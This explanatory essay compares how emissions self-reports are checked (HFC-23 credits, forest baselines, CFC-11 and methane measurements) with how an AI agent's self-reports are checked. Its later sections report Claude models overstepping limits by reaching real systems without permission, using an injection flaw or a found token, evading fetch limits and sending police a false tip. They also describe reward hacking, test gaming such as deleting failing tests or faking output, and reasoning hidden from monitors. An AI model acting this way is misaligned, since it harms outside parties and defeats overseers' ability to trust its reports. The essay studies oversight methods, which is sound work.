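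The arithmetic of an invented factory shows how. Suppose it makes 10,000 tonnes of the cooling chemical a year, destroys all its HFC-23 and earns one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent that it keeps out of the air:

- If the waste is 2% of production, the factory destroys 200 tonnes of HFC-23 and earns 2.4 million credits.
- If it runs the process less carefully and the waste rises to 3%, it destroys 300 tonnes and earns 3.6 million credits.

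In both cases, the factory releases no HFC-23 and reports accurately. Yet it earns the extra 1.2 million credits by destroying gas it didn't need to make. If a buyer uses those credits to justify 1.2 million tonnes of its own emissions, total emissions are higher than if the factory had kept its waste at 2%.

Checking the amount of waste destroyed would not reveal the problem, and neither would measuring emissions with a perfect instrument on a nearby tower. Someone would have to ask why the factory produced so much waste. Alternatively, the scheme could cap credits at the factory's waste rate from before the scheme began, which would remove the reward for running the process badly. That cap requires a reliable record of the earlier rate, and a factory that expects the cap has a reason to raise its waste before the scheme starts.

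Stanley says only that the scheme "was thought to create a perverse incentive", and gives no figures for how many factories responded to it. But the incentive doesn't depend on anyone lying, which makes it relevant to AI. By inference, a coding agent rewarded for every bug it reports and fixes could earn more by writing bugs first. Its reports would be true, and a checker could confirm every fix from its log. Training a model to confess its rule-breaking could have the same defect if the model earned more for confessing honestly than for obeying the rule.

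### A forest that might have been cut down

The HFC-23 factory at least had a physical quantity of gas to weigh. A project that protects a forest earns credits for trees that would otherwise have fallen, so its credits depend on a rate of clearing that never occurred. A simplified formula is:

credits = forest area × (assumed clearing rate − observed clearing rate) × CO₂ per hectare

Imagine a project that protects 100,000 hectares. Over a year, loggers and farmers clear 0.5% of it, or 500 hectares. Clearing a hectare releases 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. With the same forest and the same year, the number of credits depends entirely on what rate the project assumes for a world without it:

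| Assumed clearing without the project | Hectares counted as saved | Credits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 500 | 200,000 |
| 2% | 1,500 | 600,000 |
| 3% | 2,500 | 1,000,000 |

If the project assumes 2% and the true rate would have been 1%, it sells 600,000 credits for a reduction of 200,000 tonnes, so two thirds of the credits represent no benefit to the climate. Measuring the forest more accurately would hardly help, because a 10% error in the 500 hectares of observed clearing changes the total by 20,000 credits, while the one-percentage-point error in the assumed rate changes it by 400,000.

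A verifier can check the observed clearing against satellite images and the carbon per hectare against sample plots. Judging the assumed rate requires comparing the project with similar forests that had no protection. The result depends on which forests count as similar, and a developer gains by choosing ones that loggers are clearing quickly. A baseline set beforehand will also credit the project for the whole decline in clearing if the price of beef falls and ranchers across the region stop clearing land.

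No one can observe how much forest would have been lost without a project, so a project can dispute criticism of its baseline. A researcher who argues that the baseline was too high must build another one from comparison forests, and the project can object that those forests were closer to a road or had different owners. Those differences may be real. But a reviewer can check whether projects as a group tend to overstate the forest loss they prevented, compared with estimates from comparison forests, because random errors should have led some projects to claim too little.

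Overstated claims have damaged the voluntary carbon market. *Scoping Corruption in Voluntary Carbon Markets* (Marks and Scotland, 2025) describes a boom in the early 2020s that ended after investigations alleged that some credits had smaller climate benefits than claimed and reporters uncovered cases of fraud. Demand fell and prices collapsed. A project developer normally chooses which registry's standard to follow, whereas a power plant in the EU needs its regulator to approve its method in advance.

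Marks and Scotland found only three convictions for bribery or money laundering connected with an offset project, though fraud cases were more common. They conclude that the evidence is too thin to say whether corruption is worse than in other markets. The small number of convictions is weak evidence about the quality of the credits. A developer can choose a generous baseline without bribing anyone or breaking a law, and an optimistic assumption is far harder to prosecute than a forged coal test.

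### Ending the duty to report

A government can also stop collecting emissions figures. Congress ordered the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program in 2008, and the program began collecting data in 2010. It covers about 8,200 large emitters (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*), and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used the data to compile the national inventory.

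In September 2025, EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* proposed to end the reporting requirement for 46 of the program's 47 categories of emitter. In the remaining category, oil and gas, it would end the requirement for local gas distribution and suspend it for everything else until reporting year 2034.

The program was still in force in October 2026, but its future was uncertain. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions from 31 March to 30 October 2026. The repeal was only a proposal as of 13 October, according to Jones (2026) in *EPA Regulatory Plan Signals Emissions Shift*. Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* notes that in the summer EPA had also added a rule to its agenda that seemed intended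 to postpone the deadline again.

The agency bases its case mainly on cost, estimating savings of about $303 million a year, according to Sidley's *EPA Proposes Overhaul of Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program*. That averages roughly $37,000 per emitter, although oil and gas companies account for most of the savings. The agency also argues that the program "has no material impact on improving human health and the environment", as quoted in ESG Post's *US EPA extends greenhouse gas reporting deadline to October 2026*.

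Although filing a report doesn't remove any gas from the air, a regulator needs to know who emits what to set or enforce a limit, and people living near a plant need to know too. Environmental groups argue for the public's need to know. NRDC's *EPA Further Moves to Bury Climate Pollution Data* accuses the EPA of hiding pollution data from the public.

Many companies asked the agency to keep at least part of the program. Some need the figures to satisfy foreign laws or to show customers that their products have a low carbon footprint, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. A company's own claim is worth more if it follows an official method that its competitors also have to use.

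Companies may support official reporting but resist making it more accurate. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) uses documents obtained under freedom-of-information law to show that oil and gas companies publicly defended the program while lobbying to weaken its revised methane rules. The revised method would make many of them report more methane. One industry consultant predicted that some companies' figures would rise four to ten times, while another expected reported methane to rise by about 16%. Part of such an increase would be gas that companies were already releasing but not reporting. A company that adopts a better method can therefore look worse than a competitor that keeps the old one. By inference, an AI developer may face the same problem if it starts testing harder for false reports and publishes a higher rate.

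States are filling some of the gap. New York adopted its own mandatory program in December 2025 and expects the first reports in June 2027. But at least nine state programs refer to the federal rules in some way. New Jersey requires gas utilities to use the federal methods without saying which version, so a repeal could leave that requirement without a method. California avoided this by specifying dated versions. The state figures will also be harder to compare, because New York counts each gas's warming effect over 20 years, while California and the federal program count it over 100.

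### Which AI self-reports can a record settle?

Statements about completed actions are the AI self-reports most like metered fuel data, because a log can confirm them. The Chinese cases show two ways such reports can still go wrong. The agent may misread a correct record, as happened in Beijing, or it may produce the evidence itself, as with the forged coal tests.

Some statements about actions also contain a hidden baseline. "I fixed a fault that would have crashed the server" reports a fix, which the log can confirm, and a crash that never happened. "This saved you four hours" compares the agent's time with the time that a person would have needed. A reader who finds the fix in the log may believe the whole sentence, much as a buyer of forest credits may be reassured by accurate satellite images of the trees that are still standing. The following comparison is an inference from the emissions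 cases:

| Self-report | What a reliable record can confirm | What else a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| "All 212 tests passed." | The command and its result | Nothing, for this claim alone |
| "My fix prevented a crash." | The fix | A run of the old version under the same conditions |
| "I am 90% sure." | Whether this answer was right | Many other answers given with the same confidence |
| "I refused because the request was dangerous." | The refusal | Runs with a similar but harmless request |
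| "I would not resist being shut down." | Nothing yet | The system's conduct when someone really shuts it down |

A checker can often restore software to its starting point and run the task again, which is a large advantage over checking a forest. In the word game described earlier, Pan and colleagues measured how much selection helped by running some games with random selection. This let them observe the baseline, which an offset project has to assume. Reruns can also test an AI's stated reasons, as in the earlier loan example.

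Reruns are less useful when the original conditions involved other people or a live website, since neither will return to its earlier state. They help least with promises about situations nobody can stage convincingly, such as a real shutdown, so those promises remain the most like an offset baseline.

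## What have satellites and air measurements shown about reported emissions?

Measurements of the air have revealed large errors in the official figures for at least three gases: HFC-23, CFC-11 and methane. These measurements don't use the emitter's own records, where a verifier can miss a forgery, as the Chinese coal tests showed. They are much less useful for finding out who made an error or whether it was deliberate. When satellites find a methane leak, the government or company responsible usually doesn't respond.

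### Weighing a gas across the whole atmosphere

The simplest method treats the atmosphere as one well-mixed box. Emissions add gas to the box each year, while sunlight and chemical reactions destroy some of what is already there. The concentration rises if more enters than disappears, so:

emissions = yearly growth + yearly loss

HFC-23, the waste gas whose destruction once earned carbon credits, suits this method because it lasts long enough for winds to spread it around the world. Scientists measure it at remote stations, where no single factory dominates the readings. The *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) gives an average concentration of 36.8 parts per trillion for 2023, up 0.97 from 2022.

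Two constants are needed to convert these readings into tonnes. One part per trillion of HFC-23 in the atmosphere weighs about 12,400 tonnes, because the atmosphere contains about 1.77 × 10²⁰ moles of air (a mole is a fixed number of molecules) and a mole of HFC-23 weighs 70 grams. The gas has an average lifetime of about 228 years, so roughly 1/228 of it disappears each year.

Growth: 0.97 × 12,400 t ≈ 12,000 t

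Loss: 36.8 × 12,400 t / 228 ≈ 2,000 t

Emissions: 12,000 t + 2,000 t ≈ 14,000 t

Montzka and colleagues' own figure, from a model that divides the atmosphere into 12 boxes, is 14,200 tonnes, give or take 700. Assuming a lifetime of 200 or 250 years would change the total by less than 300 tonnes, because most of the result comes from the measured growth.

### The missing HFC-23

Countries' reports for 2023 accounted for only about 2,000 tonnes. Montzka and colleagues put the gap at 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes. The gap has about the same effect on the climate as 150 of the hypothetical coal plants from the first section.

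Measurement error is unlikely to explain the gap. From 1995 to 2014, the measured and expected totals differed by an average of only 700 tonnes a year. A satellite instrument that measures HFC-23 higher in the atmosphere has also found almost the same growth since 2012 as the ground stations. Other sources don't explain the gap either. Less than 220 tonnes of HFC-23 a year forms in the air from other industrial gases, and adding every known industrial source raises the expected total to 3,700 tonnes at most.

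The gap grew from almost nothing in 2014 to about 15,000 tonnes within five years. Over the same period, a few developing countries reported a similar increase in the amount of HFC-23 they destroyed or used up as a raw material. The timing suggests that some of the reported destruction may never have taken place, which would explain the gap.

At least some of the reported destruction did take place. HFC-23 emissions in 2023 equalled 1.1% of the output of HCFC-22, the refrigerant whose production creates HFC-23 as waste. That is about half the level expected if factories had released all their waste gas, but several times the 0.1% to 0.3% that the reports imply. Air measurements can show that the gas is still escaping without showing the cause, and Montzka and colleagues don't choose between false reports of destruction and an unknown source.

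To find out where the gas escapes, researchers need stations closer to the factories. One is at Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju. When the wind brings air from an industrial region, the concentration of the gas at Gosan rises above its background level. Researchers use a weather model to trace the path of that air, then calculate which pattern of emissions best fits a long series of readings.

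The Gosan measurements imply that eastern China released 5,600 ± 700 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2023, while China reported 900 tonnes for the whole country. The true discrepancy is probably larger, since the measurements cover only part of China. Eastern China alone accounts for about 40% of the global gap.

Smaller discrepancies exist elsewhere, with some reports too low and others too high. Measurements in north-western Europe imply emissions of 150 tonnes a year from seven countries that together reported about 20. Australia reported 55 tonnes, but measurements there imply 25.

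All the regional estimates account for only 43% of global emissions, which leaves about 8,100 tonnes with no known origin. There are no recent regional estimates for Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia or the United States. But these five countries reported generating only about 1,700 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2023, about 7% of the total from factories. If those reports are right, releasing all of it would not account for most of the missing gas. The rest would have to come from parts of China that the stations cover poorly, or from sources that nobody has reported.

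### How researchers traced CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used widely to make insulating foam. It damages the ozone layer, so countries agreed under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, to stop producing it by 2010. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, but its concentration in the atmosphere was falling, as expected.

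In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. The amount was still falling, so anyone who checked only the direction of the trend would have found nothing wrong, but the mass balance showed that it was falling too slowly. The team estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, and concluded that someone was probably making the gas again.

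A year later, a team led by Matthew Rigby and Sunyoung Park used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes of the increase to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11. This evidence mattered because the air measurements could not be used to pinpoint individual factories.

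After China stepped up its inspections, global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their level before the increase. Emissions from eastern China fell too. Researchers could confidently attribute only about 40% to 60% of the original increase to the Chinese source. They never located the rest, because large parts of the world have no stations near enough to detect regional emissions.

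The CFC-11 case is the best evidence that outside measurement can lead to a correction, but HFC-23 has not had a similar correction. Its emissions in 2023 were 16% below their 2018 and 2019 peak, yet most of the gap between reported and measured emissions remained. The rules may partly explain the difference. Any new production of CFC-11 for foam was illegal, while factories may still generate HFC-23 and must destroy it only "to the extent practicable".

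### Methane from orbit

Methane is easier to trace to individual sites, because some satellites can detect the plume from a single leak. The gas absorbs particular wavelengths of infrared light. An instrument in orbit measures how much of that light is missing from the sunlight the ground reflects, and software turns the result into a map of extra methane. Most analysts then estimate the rate of the leak as follows:

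leak rate = effective wind speed × extra methane / plume length

The satellite doesn't measure the wind, so any error in the weather data carries over into its estimate of a methane leak. According to *Unlocking credible space-based methane sensing through a year-long single-blind test*, the French company Kayrros calculates an effective wind speed by multiplying the wind speed ten meters above the ground by 0.34 and adding 0.44. If that wind blows at 3 meters per second, the effective speed is 1.46 meters per second. For a plume 1,000 meters long that contains 200 kilograms of extra methane, multiplying the effective speed by the mass and dividing by the length gives a leak rate of 0.29 kilograms per second, or about 1,050 kilograms per hour. If the wind was really blowing at 4 meters per second, the same image would imply about 1,300 kilograms per hour.

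MethaneSAT, a satellite that belonged to a subsidiary of the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, measured total methane emissions from whole oil and gas regions, including leaks too small to detect individually. The 45 regions it covered account for half of the world's onshore oil and gas production. According to MethaneSAT results published in 2026, these regions emitted 50% more methane than two widely used inventories show.

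That average combines errors in opposite directions. Emissions were three times the inventory figure in regions where gas made up at least 20% of the energy produced, but 30% below it in regions that produced mainly oil. A government that added 50% to every figure would therefore make the figures for oil regions less accurate.

These gaps don't prove that anyone lied. One of the two inventories comes from the EPA and the other, the Emissions Database for Global Atmospheric Research, from researchers at the European Commission. Both rely heavily on emission factors and engineering estimates rather than simply adding up what companies measured, and a factor can be wrong even when everyone applies it correctly.

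Suppose an inventory uses an emission factor of 5 kilograms per hour for each of a region's 1,000 wells, for a total of 5,000 kilograms per hour. If ten wells have broken valves and each leaks an extra 500 kilograms per hour, the true total is 10,000. The inventory then reports half the true emissions, although nobody falsified anything. A factor based on old, leaky equipment could just as easily make the estimate for a modern field too high. Bad factors would therefore be expected to cause errors in both directions, whereas deliberate understatement would only make estimates too low. Some companies could still be hiding leaks even when a set of estimates contains both kinds of error.

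MethaneSAT also found that leaks are spread very unevenly. In the production areas of eight major American regions, 40% of the methane came from places that produced less than 7% of the oil and gas. Those places emitted about nine times as much methane per unit of oil and gas as the rest. An estimate that multiplies output by a single average emission rate will miss most of that difference.

Faulty factors can't excuse a company for not reporting a leak it was required to report. SEJ's *Satellite Detects 166 Major Methane Leaks at New Mexico Oil and Gas* (2026) summarizes a study in which two campaign groups counted 166 major leaks at 121 sites over 16 months. State rules require operators to report such leaks, but few of these appear in the state's records. That looks like misstatement by omission, but some operators may not have known about their leaks, and a satellite image can't show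 whether they did.

### Testing the satellites

Outside measurements can be wrong too, whether they are of gas leaks or AI systems. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Michigan run single-blind tests of methane satellites by releasing gas at a rate that only they know. The teams that analyze the images then have to say whether there is a plume and how large the leak is.

The largest such test ran throughout 2025 in the Arizona desert. *Satellites accurately detect methane emissions in large-scale test* (Heath, 2026) describes 481 methane releases, timed for when 11 satellites passed overhead, and 15 teams that analyzed the images independently. On clear days, the satellites built to measure methane detected nearly every plume. Under ideal conditions, with few clouds and moderate wind, the instruments reliably detected leaks of about 50 to 200 kilograms per hour.

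The timetable made it hard for teams to adjust their estimates to fit the results. Each quarter, teams had 30 days from the last release to submit estimates, and the researchers disclosed the true rates only after that. A team that missed the deadline was excluded from that quarter. One team later improved its wind calculation in a way that would have lowered its earlier estimates, but the researchers kept its original figures.

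Earlier tests had smaller samples and weaker results. In *Single-blind validation of space-based point-source detection*, five teams identified 71% of all releases, which ranged from 200 to 7,200 kilograms per hour. In *Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents*, Sherwin, El Abbadi and colleagues (2024) made 82 releases, and only 55% of the estimates fell within 50% of the true rate. At that accuracy, nearly half the estimates of a 1,000-kilogram-per-hour leak would be below 500 or above 1,500.

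Measurements this accurate can show that an operator was wrong to report no leak at all, but they can't be used to enforce a threshold anywhere near as strict as the EU's 2% materiality level. A measurement that can be wrong by half could not detect the 4.2% understatement by the invented coal plant in the first section. Averaging many measurements would reduce random error, but not a bias such as the one caused by weather data that always understate the wind.

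The tests are also easier than real monitoring in some ways. The teams knew exactly where the gas would come from, while a satellite searching for unknown leaks has to cover a large area. The site was in a desert with little cloud cover. Participation was voluntary, and two organizations the researchers approached declined.

MethaneSAT took images of 12 releases, but its team submitted no results, and the researchers never learned why. The test therefore provides no independent check on the 50% figure. Even with results, a single release point would be a poor test of a satellite designed to measure emissions from a whole region.

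### What the instruments miss

A leak of 100 kilograms per hour, near the limit of detection in good conditions, emits 876 tonnes a year. An oil field with 1,000 wells that each leaked 10 kilograms per hour would emit a hundred times as much, yet a satellite that looks for individual plumes might find none of them. This matters because smaller sources emit most of the world's methane. Stefan Schwietzke, a scientist at the UN's methane observatory, told Eos that so-called super-emitters account for a minority of it.

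Satellites also miss leaks that come and go. *Global Methane Tracker 2026* (2026) notes that emissions from coal mines tend to be more persistent than oil and gas leaks. Suppose a faulty valve leaks 10% of the time, at random, and a satellite gets one clear view a week. The chance that it catches the leak at least once in four weeks is:

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

If it does detect the leak, an analyst who assumed that the valve had leaked all month would overstate its emissions tenfold. A single image is therefore good evidence that a leak occurred but weak evidence about a yearly total.

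Instruments also can't always identify who is responsible for emissions. The best methane satellites have pixels about 25 to 30 meters wide, which is usually enough to pick out a site, but two companies may have equipment side by side. Identifying the source is much harder for HFC-23. The Gosan station can trace emissions to eastern China, but someone has to visit the factories there to find out which ones are releasing the gas.

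Outside measurement also depends on expensive equipment that can fail. MethaneSAT cost about $88 million, according to press reports, and its operators lost contact with it in June 2025 after roughly a year of measurements. Other satellites have since expanded coverage. But *The More We Look, the More We Find* (Schmeisser and Gordon, 2026) points out, in discussing the newly launched Tanager-2, that better detection may raise estimates of emissions. The number of known leaks could therefore rise because more satellites are looking for them, even if the number of actual leaks is falling.

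### What happens after an alert

In 2023 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) launched the Methane Alert and Response System, which sends governments and companies free alerts about large leaks that satellites detect. The system had issued more than 5,000 alerts in 33 countries by June 2026, according to a UNEP announcement in Pollution Online, *UNEP, Partners Ramp Up Efforts To Address Major Methane Leaks* (2026).

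Few recipients reply to UNEP's alerts. OGN, an energy news outlet, reported in October 2025 that the response rate was 1% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. By June 2026 it was still only 13%. A response means that someone investigated the alert and sent information back to UNEP, even if they repaired nothing. The rate counts sources rather than individual alerts. According to New Energy World, it is the number of sources for which UNEP received an answer over the previous 12 months, divided by the number for which it sent an alert in that period.

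Ten countries respond to at least 80% of their alerts, so a high response rate is possible. But the global rate is 13%, so those ten can account for at most about a sixth of the sources. The countries with most of the leaks respond far less often. Earthworks' *Big Oil's Big Methane Is Still a Big Problem*, citing UNEP, gives a rate of 2% for the United States.

Confirmed repairs and other fixes are still few, but they rose from 25 in October 2025 to 46, across 13 countries, in November 2026, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). One source can set off many alerts, so dividing 46 by 5,000 would understate the success rate. Even a few fixes can prevent a lot of pollution. UNEP credits its alerts in 2025 with the repair of at least 19 leaks that had released a total of 1,200 tonnes of methane a day. In Algeria, an alert led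 to the repair of a leak that had lasted for decades.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) and UNEP's methane observatory have proposed a procedure for governments that want to respond faster. In IEA's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, the deadline depends on the size of the leak and how often it recurs. For the most urgent cases, the whole process should take 30 days:

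1. The government assigns an official to the alert within 24 hours.
2. The official notifies the likely operator within another 24 hours.
3. The operator has ten days to find the source, fix it or plan a repair, and report back.
4. The official has ten days to verify the operator's response.
5. The government has eight days to record the case and inform UNEP.

In the third step, the operator is again reporting on itself, which was the original problem. UNEP can help with the fourth step by using satellites to check whether the leak has stopped. The procedure isn't binding, and the IEA recommends that governments give officials clear legal authority to demand an answer and a repair.

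UNEP wants the response rate to reach 80% by 2030, but some governments are moving to end or delay methane rules. In October 2026 President Trump announced that he was ending the previous administration's methane regulations. Colman, Weise and Schonhardt (2026) report in *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug* that the EPA was also about to eliminate penalties for super-emitters, and that the EU was preparing to delay its own methane rules. The US and the EU both cited the price and supply of energy.

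## What could play the satellite's part for an AI system?

No single record of an AI system's behavior does everything a good measurement of the air can. Logs of the system's commands come closest. In 2026 they revealed break-ins that developers hadn't known about, although one was discovered about seven months late.

The emissions cases suggest three properties that make an outside measurement useful for checking a report:

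- Independence: the reporter does not produce the measurement and cannot alter it.
- Coverage: it picks up conduct that nobody declared.
- Traceability: someone can follow it back to a source, such as a factory or, for AI, a particular model working on a particular task.

Gas measurements rarely have all three in full. Researchers can't trace the HFC-23 measured at Gosan to a factory, and methane satellites miss small and intermittent leaks.

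The table applies the same properties to five records of an AI system's behavior. The ratings are inferences from how each record works.

| Record | Independence | Coverage | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool and network logs | High, if the agent can't edit them | Whatever passes through the logged channels | High, down to the command |
| Files and test suites after the task | Partial, because the agent made the changes but a checker can inspect them | Lasting changes, in places someone looks | Partial, and poor if several agents edit the same files |
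| Records held by outside parties | High | Only conduct that reached that party | Often low |
| Written reasoning | None, because the model writes it | Whatever the model happens to write | High |
| Internal activations | Partial, because the model produces them but not as a message | Whatever someone has built a detector for | High for the moment, low for the meaning |

Developers often store several of these together in a transcript, which contains the model's text, its commands and their results. The results come from other software, so they are much better evidence than the text around them. A network log adds the addresses a machine contacted. If an agent runs a script that uploads a file, the tool log may show only the script's name, while the network log shows the upload.

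### Checking "All 212 tests passed"

Suppose a coding agent repairs a billing program and finishes with "I ran the tests and all 212 passed." The best record to check first is the tool log, which should contain the test command, the time, the output and the exit code (a number that signals success or failure). If the agent couldn't edit the log, this entry confirms that it ran the command and got the recorded result.

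The entry could still mislead a reader about the state of the program:

- The agent ran the tests at 14:05 and changed the code again at 14:20, so the result describes an older version.
- The project began with 220 tests, and the agent deleted the eight that failed.
- The agent replaced the test program with a script that prints "212 passed". The log accurately records what the script printed.
- The agent wrote code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers, without repairing anything.

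A checker can catch the first three problems by copying the finished program to a clean machine, restoring the original 220 tests and running them. The code that recognizes its test inputs would pass again, so the checker also needs tests the agent has never seen.

Even then, some things would remain unchecked. If no test covers refunds, the program could overcharge every customer who returns something and still pass. The tests also wouldn't show what else the agent did during the task, such as sending customer data to an outside server. The agent's written reasoning is the weakest confirmation of all, because an agent that writes "all the tests pass now" there is only repeating its own claim.

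### What Anthropic found in its logs

In July 2026 Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. The search found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real organizations' systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

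Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four again is a good sign, although Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like when it designed the search.

Anthropic next looked for milder cases. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a token or fee that protected data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

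Most of these actions happened during ordinary tasks. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (Park, 2026), a Korean-language summary of the report, describes a scientific analysis that required a public tool on a university's server. When the tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview obtained the tool's code from the server. It then did the calculation there by using an injection flaw, which makes a website run a visitor's input as a command. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 found an access token in the settings file of a local government's map site and used it to query the server directly.

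None of these discoveries depended on the model admitting anything, which is the main advantage of logs over self-reports. Anthropic runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times, so even rare behavior is likely to appear somewhere in the transcripts, but someone has to look for it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that before July the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward.

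The delay is easiest to measure in a case from Philadelphia. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website while working on a task that told it to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, Anthropic told the police on 7 October, so the delay was 81 days.

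The police website had its own record of the false tip Claude submitted. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the submission was labeled as spam and never reached the police, who found it only after Anthropic called them. The record was fully independent of Claude, but nobody had recognized what it was before that call. Outsiders do sometimes notice an AI system's behavior and report it. The operator of da.gd, a link-shortening service, contacted Anthropic about Claude's use of it, though Park notes that Anthropic had noticed the behavior first.

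The October report can't be used to estimate how often Claude does such things. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed. It also contains no independent verification, although the police found the false tip in their own records. Anthropic says its new monitoring tools blocked every case it described, but it already knew about those cases, and the tools may do worse on new kinds of misconduct.

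### Written reasoning

A model's written reasoning may reveal things no log can, such as a plan, but it isn't independent of the model. It is most credible when it counts against the model. If an agent writes "I'll delete the failing tests" and the log then shows the deletion, a checker has good evidence that the deletion was deliberate.

A model's reasoning is much weaker evidence when it contains nothing suspicious than when it does. In the hint experiments by Chen and colleagues, models usually didn't mention the hints that had influenced their answers, and GPT-6 Astra can often keep its reasoning to a subject someone else has chosen. Similarly, an inspector at a power plant would learn a lot from an internal memo that discussed forging coal samples, but very little from one that didn't.

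Developers can also make this record unreliable by accident. If training rewards or penalizes what a model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to hide how it reached its answers. Anthropic tries to avoid rewarding or penalizing reasoning, but found that configuration errors had led it to do so in a fraction of its training runs. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, partly to fix the problem.

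Training can also teach a model to write for whoever might be grading it. In February, Anthropic noticed Claude Mythos Preview leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model also kept adding excessive disclaimers, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty. A reader who took these disclaimers as a sign of candor would have been misled. Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove both habits.

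### Readings of internal activations

Activations are the numbers that a model computes on its way to each word. They are attractive evidence because the model doesn't write them for a reader. The simplest way to use them is a probe, a small formula that turns many activations into one score:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations, and w₁ to wₙ and b are fixed numbers. To build a probe for false statements, researchers record the activations for statements they know to be true or false, then choose the values of w₁ to wₙ and b that best separate the two groups. The probe then flags any new statement whose score exceeds a threshold.

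*AuditBench* (2026), a set of models with hidden behaviors for testing auditors' methods, lists probes and two other approaches. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activity into features that people can try to label, such as one that is active when the text is about deception. Activation oracles give ordinary-language answers to questions about a model's activity, which are easier to read than a list of numbers but can be wrong.

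These tools sometimes point to conduct that the written reasoning leaves out. *The Myth, The Model, The Sandwich*, a personal blog post about Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, describes a case in which the model gave a confidence interval that was narrow but not suspiciously so. Features associated with strategic manipulation became active, while the visible reasoning mentioned neither rules nor deception. The blogger also warns that the tools can produce false descriptions. This single secondhand account shows what the tools might add, but we can't tell from it how often they are right.

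Even a fairly accurate probe would raise many false alarms if false reports were rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 reports are false, and that a probe catches 95% of the false reports and wrongly flags 1% of the true ones:

| Assumed performance | False reports caught | True reports flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| On familiar cases: catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
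| On new cases: catches 60%, wrongly flags 5% | 60 | 495 | 11% |

The second row assumes that the probe does worse on kinds of statement missing from its training data. This is a risk because a probe trained on simple falsehoods, such as wrong capital cities, may have learned something about those sentences rather than about falsehood in general. Old emission factors fail in a similar way when inventory compilers apply them to modern equipment.

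False alarms take up reviewers' time, and reviewers who see many of them may also start to dismiss correct warnings. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use longer. Those monitors didn't read activations, but people would have to judge a probe's warnings in the same way.

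A probe may miss some misstatements. If an agent reviewed nine of ten files and described only those nine, every sentence in its report could be true. An agent that misread a test result might also show none of the activity associated with deception, so a probe for dishonesty would miss the error, though someone checking the log would catch it.

### Audits with a planted objective

To test whether auditors can discover what a model conceals, researchers can plant something for them to find, much as the Arizona researchers released gas to test methane satellites.

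Anthropic ran such an exercise in 2025. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), one group trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, then investigated the language model by testing its behavior, using tools to read its internals and searching its training data.

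*AuditBench* notes that three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed had no access to the training data, and the successful teams relied heavily on samples of it. An outside auditor may also lack that access, much like a power plant's verifier who could inspect the chimney but not the coal invoices.

Three out of four shouldn't be treated as a 75% detection rate, because all four teams examined the same model and they didn't have the same access. The exercise also couldn't measure false alarms, because that model did have a hidden objective. A team that always reported a hidden objective might still have named the wrong one, but nobody tested whether it would also report one in a harmless model.

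*AuditBench* extends the method to a wider range of planted behaviors and varies how strongly the models were trained to conceal them. It compares auditing tools on the same set of models, which should make it easier to tell whether a tool works on only one kind of hidden behavior. But researchers had to think of each planted objective. An objective that arose by accident during training could leave different traces, just as a leaking valve may be harder to find than a gas release at a known location.

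### No total to compare with

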